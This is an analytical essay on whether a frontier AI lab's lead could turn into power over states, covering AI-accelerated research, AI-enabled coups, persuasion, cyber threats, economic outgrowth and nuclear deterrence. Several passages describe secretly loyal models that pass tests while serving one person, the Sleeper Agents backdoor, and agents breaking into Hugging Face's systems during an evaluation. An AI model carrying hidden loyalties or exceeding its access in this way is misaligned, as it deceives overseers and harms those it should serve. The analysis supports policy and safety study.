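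Followers may find it harder to catch up in future. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that improvements in training methods have helped most when developers also used more computing power. In the extreme case they describe, better methods do not help a developer that lacks the chips to use them. A small group that discovered or stole a laboratory's methods would then gain little.

### Withholding the strongest models

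A company can also extend its lead by limiting who uses its best model. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted access to the cyber functions of its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

Withholding a model makes it harder to copy by distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness on cyber tasks. This is plausible because distillation can copy only the skills that appear in the stronger model's answers.

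Restricting access to a model does not stop another company from reaching the same capability independently. The two jumps in capability that AISI observed in April 2026 came from different companies, so neither company could have kept that level of skill to itself by restricting its own model.

Secrecy also makes leads hard to measure, because public rankings mostly compare models that outsiders can test. A laboratory with an unreleased model might be further ahead than the rankings show, and it could use that model to build the next one.

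### AI that speeds up AI research

If better AI makes AI research faster, the leader could pull away from its rivals. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

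About 30,000 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks) were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Laboratory leaders who can give work to agents need fewer employees to cooperate. But the figures come from Anthropic itself, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that using AI to assess AI's work carries risks.

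If Claude instantly did the 26 per cent of the work it leads, and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. But people still have to check what it produces, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

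Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their model links three quantities:

- Research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of given ability. Both have grown about threefold a year, so they assume that 1 per cent more effort eventually yields about 1 per cent more efficiency.
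- Better efficiency makes models more capable. A gain of 1 per cent adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch index.
- More capable models add to research effort. Nobody has measured this well, so call the increase *x* per cent for each index point.

A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065*x* per cent to research effort, which produces a further efficiency gain of 0.065*x* per cent. Progress accelerates if *x* is above about 15, because each gain is then larger than the one before. At lower values, the extra gains shrink and the acceleration fades.

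Cunningham and colleagues estimated *x* from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers thought Claude had made them four times as productive. The company's models had improved by 16 index points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit.

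However, the return may have risen recently above this average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the return would be about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing. Writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, two of them said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

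Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and found that it became effectively unlimited within six years if AI did all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. But this assumes much more automation than Claude leading a quarter of one company's research under human supervision.

A shortage of chips could stop an acceleration early, because researchers need them for experiments as well as for training the final model. Experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI might also improve mainly at work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and only slowly at other work.

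Laboratories may also slow down deliberately. Ghaffary reports in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, and that the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slower pace. A leader that paused alone would give its rivals time to catch up.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

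Researchers often measure a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that METR had found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Recent estimates suggest time horizons double about every four months.

At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks twice as long as its rival can, and one twelve months ahead can handle tasks eight times as long. In general, the ratio of task lengths is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. The table also shows slower and faster progress.

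| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 64 times |

A lead of a given number of months is therefore a much larger lead in capability when progress is fast. Suppose a laboratory is four months ahead, and its AI then speeds up its research so that its capability doubles every two months instead of every four. Its rival reaches the same point four months later and speeds up equally. By then the leader's capability has doubled twice, so it is four times the rival's instead of twice. That ratio holds unless research accelerates again or the rival finds a shortcut.

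These factors describe performance on tests, which does not translate directly into military strength. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. A real opponent would notice some attacks, repair the weakness and strike back. Armed forces also need weapons, fuel and people, and the supply of these does not double every four months.

How much a small improvement matters can also depend on whether it lets a model complete a task. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. Matching the stronger model that far would have been of little use to an attacker who needed the later steps.

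Even if the factors did measure fighting strength, an eightfold lead would not have been enough in the earlier example of 1,000 soldiers against five armies of 10,000. In the easiest case, the small force needed to be a little over ten times as effective as its opponents.

A larger rival could also make up for weaker models by running more copies of them. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that a one-point gain on the index is equivalent to about 16 to 35 per cent more computing power for running AI researchers. The eight-point gap between closed and open-weight models would then be equivalent to 3 to 11 times as much computing power. This range is very rough because the estimates are old and combine two separate studies. But a state with eleven times as many chips as a laboratory might match the laboratory's research output with models several months behind, if it could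 divide the work among many copies.

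## Whether a lead in AI could become power over states, 2025–2026

Suppose a frontier laboratory, or the few people who run it, gains a lead over its rivals and keeps it for several months. The lead alone brings no territory, taxes or soldiers. Writers on AI have proposed four ways to turn such a lead into power: taking over a state from within, winning over its factions, threatening its computer networks, and outgrowing every other economy.

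### AI-enabled coups

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers must obey the plotters, officials must keep the government running, and any of them can refuse or raise the alarm. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could do much of this work, so that a very small group could seize a state.

Having fewer accomplices would help the plotters a great deal. Suppose a plot fails if any member talks, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet. Fifty people then have about a 0.5 per cent chance of keeping the secret, while five have a 59 per cent chance.

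Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make such a coup possible. The most visible is AI systems' loyalty to one leader. A head of state could commission AI systems for the army and civil service that obeyed him rather than the law. Assad fell in 2024 partly because his soldiers stopped fighting, but machines built to obey him would have kept fighting.

AI systems might also have secret loyalties. A senior laboratory employee or an intruder could train a model to behave normally in tests while serving one person's interests. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and governments might install the new models without knowing about the loyalty.

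Researchers have already trained simple hidden behaviours into AI models. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But it was a fixed response to one cue, whereas a secretly loyal model would have to pursue someone's interests through long and unfamiliar tasks without being detected.

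The remaining danger is that a few people might have sole use of models far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. Laboratories already withhold some capabilities for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. This keeps the capabilities away from criminals, but it also means fewer people can use them.

People with these advantages could take power by gaining control of the armed forces' AI systems or by building forces of their own. An elected leader could instead use AI to gradually weaken the courts and the legislature until no election could remove him.

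In the illustration based on Lanchester's laws, the small force did best when it had to beat only one rival and could then recruit from it. A successful coup would let a small group take over one rival and recruit from it without a battle. The gain could be very large, since the United States alone produces about a quarter of the world's output. AI might also make it easier to rule afterwards by doing much of the administrative work that used to require loyal people.

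All this depends on governments first giving AI systems much more of their work. Soldiers, police and officials are still people who can refuse an order. Claude led only about a quarter of the research at Anthropic in August 2026, under human supervision. A coup would also give the plotters control of only one state, and they would still have to deal with all the others.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest ways to prevent such coups. Developers could train models to refuse to help with one, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest models among several institutions. Governments could require military AI to obey the law and avoid relying on a single supplier. These measures would force plotters to win over more people again. A group that replaced its human accomplices with AI would also have few people left to check the AI, and a model with different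 goals might end up with the power the group had seized.

### Advice and persuasion

A small actor may not need a coup if a state's own factions will do what the actor wants. Kokotajlo imagined a scenario in which a group that took advice from AI systems defeated groups that did not. A leading laboratory could give its best advice only to the faction it preferred, as the East India Company hired out its troops to one claimant against another.

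There is now good evidence that AI can persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

A small persuasive effect can decide a close election. If a candidate is behind by two percentage points, persuading a little more than one voter in a hundred to switch sides will change the result. An AI system can talk to millions of people at once, which no team of canvassers can do. However, rival campaigns can use AI too, and the effect of a single conversation may wear off by polling day.

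Persuading a general to betray his government is much harder. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The donation result casts some doubt on this, since donors give up money. But people often give gladly to causes they approve of, while a general who picks the losing side may be executed.

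People in that position also need more than a good argument. Mir Jafar waited at Plassey to see whether the Company's army would survive, and Oak and Swamy argue that later rulers sided with the Company because they trusted its promises more than their neighbours'. A persuasive AI does not make its owner's promises more reliable, and people who know how persuasive it is have good reason to distrust what it tells them. They can also ask a rival model, perhaps only a few months behind, whether to accept the owner's offer.

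### Threats to computer networks

AISI reported in May 2026 that a model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a company's network in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the true success rate could be from about 26 to 88 per cent. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during an evaluation, so AI agents can do serious damage outside simulations.

Paralysing a state would mean breaking into many networks at about the same time. Suppose an attacker needs to get into ten, each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of getting into all ten is 0.6 per cent if the attacker can try each network only once, but 52 per cent if it can try each one up to three times before anyone reacts. The result therefore depends heavily on whether defenders notice the failed attempts, which AISI could not measure because its test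 networks were undefended.

Even a successful attacker may gain little leverage. To make a threat believable, it has to reveal some of what it can do, which helps defenders find and fix the weakness. The Houthis could threaten ships with the same kinds of missile for years, but a software flaw is useful only until someone fixes it. Cyber threats therefore seem better suited to denying rivals the use of something, perhaps only briefly, than to ruling them.

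A laboratory may have more influence as a defender. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that in November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the country's AI laboratories its best protection against attacks that used Chinese models. A government that relies on a laboratory for protection will be reluctant to shut it down. But the laboratory keeps this influence only while no rival can offer equally good protection.

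### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The last route is faster economic growth, which requires no attack. In the nineteenth century, industrialising economies pulled far ahead of the others, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will have a similar effect. The paper says the Trump administration is laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI.

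*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers how far such a divergence might go. Forethought calls the analysis speculative. At present, large and small economies can grow at the same percentage rate, so a country that produces eight times as much as another keeps the same relative lead. But if AI and robots could do all kinds of work, a country could use its output to make more of them, which would raise output further, and growth would keep speeding up.

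The simplest version of the model makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size, so an economy that is twice as big grows twice as fast. If Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant, its output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t).

The formula eventually gives infinite output, which is impossible, so it can only describe a limited period. The table applies the formula to two separate blocs. The left-hand column shows elapsed time as a share of the time the larger bloc's output would take to become infinite.

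| Time passed | Leader's share if it starts with 60% | Leader's share if it starts with 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 25% |
| 50% | 67% | 17% |
| 90% | 86% | 5% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.5% |

A country with a quarter of the world's output would therefore fall behind if the others traded with one another and excluded it. It needs more than half to outgrow them all. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share of 25 per cent cannot rise eightfold, but it would reach about 73 per cent if American output did and everyone else's stayed the same. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

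Dependence on trade is another difficulty for a leader, because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require equipment and skills from many countries. A leader that cut itself off would have to recreate all of this, and its output would fall at first. Forethought thinks a country might accept the loss if it grew fast enough to recover within weeks or months.

The most serious objection is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting methods that others had invented. American companies that invented more advanced AI would also compete to sell it to foreign firms, which own most of the world's factories and employ most of its manual workers. Forethought describes AI systems telling workers in Germany how to build new robots in German factories. Many of the new machines would then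 be outside the United States from the start.

To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer, and keep doing so for years. Forethought considers such a ban most likely if an American-led bloc tried to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group had already taken over the United States in a coup. Secrecy would also be easier if AI systems did nearly all the research, because few employees would know anything worth stealing.

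Countries might also hesitate to join such a bloc. If the countries with 51 per cent of the world's output can leave the other 49 per cent behind, the stronger half of that bloc can later do the same to the weaker half. Indian rulers faced a similar problem when they considered what their allies would do once the Company was gone. A common ideology might hold the bloc together. A single country would not have this problem, because its government could stop regions from breaking away.

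Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, and judges this unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Then, before anyone caught up, it would have to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the roughly $400 trillion held by everyone else combined. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would need to double its capital about every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion.

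Forethought itself estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AI could do all human work. At that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world did not grow. Forethought later judged faster doubling more plausible, because AI might by then have improved far beyond human ability. It also accepted that the company's government would have strong security reasons to intervene.

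### How quickly new technology changes an economy

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the change would be so fast. They argue that a technology's economic effects depend on how quickly people put it to use, which usually takes decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. In work where mistakes can kill people, rules and caution slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, because a very capable system can do only what people give it the access and equipment to do.

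Their argument is strongest against economic outgrowth, which requires change across a whole economy. It is weaker against coups, because plotters need AI only in the army, the police and a few ministries. Wars also speed up change. Ukraine and Russia altered their drones within months, but they used components that factories already made in large numbers. A small actor would still need somebody to make its weapons.

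### Nuclear weapons

The same argument applies to military power, where a small actor would also face opponents with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that even a large lead in AI would probably not let a state dominate a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. They explained why in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice and research organisation.

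Superior wealth and weapons do not always bring obedience. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they have had little success forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes. The United States also lost wars to the North Vietnamese and the Taliban, although it had far better technology and neither opponent had nuclear weapons.

The ability to strike back after an attack protects a nuclear-armed state. An attacker could remove that ability by destroying all the state's weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry its orders, or shooting down whatever it launched. AI might help with each. For example, it can search satellite images for missiles on trucks and look for weak signs of a submarine in noisy data.

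But the attacker would have to succeed almost completely, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Submarines are also hard to find, since seawater blocks the radar used to detect ships and aircraft. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the government. The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole attack, and the threatened state can respond with cheap measures such as decoys and netting, so it does not need equally good AI.

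Specialists disagree about whether partial success would be worth anything. Many academics think an attack that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would be pointless, since the rest could still devastate the United States. But American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. If AI reduced the expected damage enough, some leaders might take risks they would now refuse.

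In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), policy researcher Govind Pimpale replies to the nuclear objection by arguing that attackers have lacked money rather than physical means. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford many satellites and interceptors, while its rivals still paid the old prices.

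His own figures suggest a smaller saving. At the two American rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI made all of that free, the total cost would fall by a factor of between two and a little over three. For a tenfold fall, the cost of building and launching the rockets would also have to drop by 68 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks much of this cost could be cut, because part of it is also office work and expensive testing. But a tenfold fall would only bring his $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile. In his example of a successful defence, the interceptor costs $100,000, which would require a hundredfold fall.

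Very fast AI progress would weaken the nuclear objection. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the key factor is whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. Those states would see a rival launching thousands of satellites but might not notice that it had become much better at analysing the intelligence it already had. Even then, he thought, leaders would hesitate to start a nuclear war based on an untested system's prediction that they would win.

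Only a large state could afford most of what Pimpale describes, and a laboratory could not build it in secret. So nuclear weapons are a formidable obstacle to a small actor attacking from outside. But only nine states have them, and they don't protect a government against a coup by people in its own capital.

### No secure base

The Portuguese could survive a defeat on land, as at Goa in 1510, because they could retreat to their ships, and the Houthis can shelter in their mountains. A frontier AI laboratory has no comparable refuge, because its models run in huge buildings that cannot move, are easy to find and need a steady supply of electricity.

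All of those buildings stand on some state's territory, and that state can cut off their power, block chip imports, arrest the managers or seize the company. The laboratory also relies on the state to enforce its contracts, protect its secrets and defend it against foreign attack. If its leaders openly tried to take power and failed, they would have nowhere to retreat. Stolen copies of a model might survive elsewhere, but whoever had them would need another large supply of chips to do much with them.

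A laboratory that moved abroad would still depend on a host state. A small state might welcome it, but a great power could threaten that state more easily than a large one, and the state would probably have to import its chips. The United States already regulates the use of computers outside its borders. On 16 November 2026 its Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

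A host government may also come to depend on the laboratory. Forethought suggests that a company seeking a monopoly would lobby hard, fight the government in court and try to make it rely on the company's services. The East India Company kept the British state's support for a long time, but Parliament could still change the terms, as it did with Pitt's India Act. A laboratory with strong support from its host is better protected, but its power is hard to separate from the host's, as was true of Kitchener's army at Omdurman.

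A laboratory has no secure base, so open conflict with its host state is a poor choice. A successful coup, by contrast, would give plotters control of the electricity, police and courts that could otherwise be used against them, but they would still have to act without the government noticing in time to stop them.

### Whether states are balancing

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted a new form of balancing in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if one state seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by hacking its computers to spoil the training of a new model and, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, no state would openly bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and thought the great powers were already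 in it.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a state can wait for a nuclear attack before it retaliates, but it must carry out sabotage before the other side's AI becomes too powerful. It therefore must know how close the rival is, which is difficult when laboratories keep their best models private. If it acts too soon, it may start a war over a project that would have failed anyway. Pimpale also thinks sabotage works only early, since a state that waits until the lead is large will face AI systems its rival has already trained.

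The United States and China have tried to reduce the danger by talking. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House announced that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents.

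Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. An unwritten understanding with no means of checking it is unlikely to restrain either side in a crisis.

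Their competition is easier to see. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that it "must stay ahead." Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. Frudd reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. China has bought few of the American chips it is allowed to buy and is developing its own.

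This is balancing much as Waltz described, since each state is building up its own strength and the United States is also trying to hold back China's. But the states are balancing against each other, and their rivalry may help the laboratories. American officials see their country's laboratories mainly as an advantage over China. Rulers in India and around the Indian Ocean similarly found a small foreign force useful while they were more worried about their neighbours. Unlike those foreign forces, a laboratory is already within its government's reach.

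The American government has used that reach cautiously. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend outside auditors as one safeguard against secret loyalties, but the accord is voluntary.

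On 22 November Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humans might be unable to keep control of AI far more capable than themselves. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though he also said care was needed. A laboratory head who breaks the accord faces no penalty comparable to those governors-general could face after Pitt's India Act.
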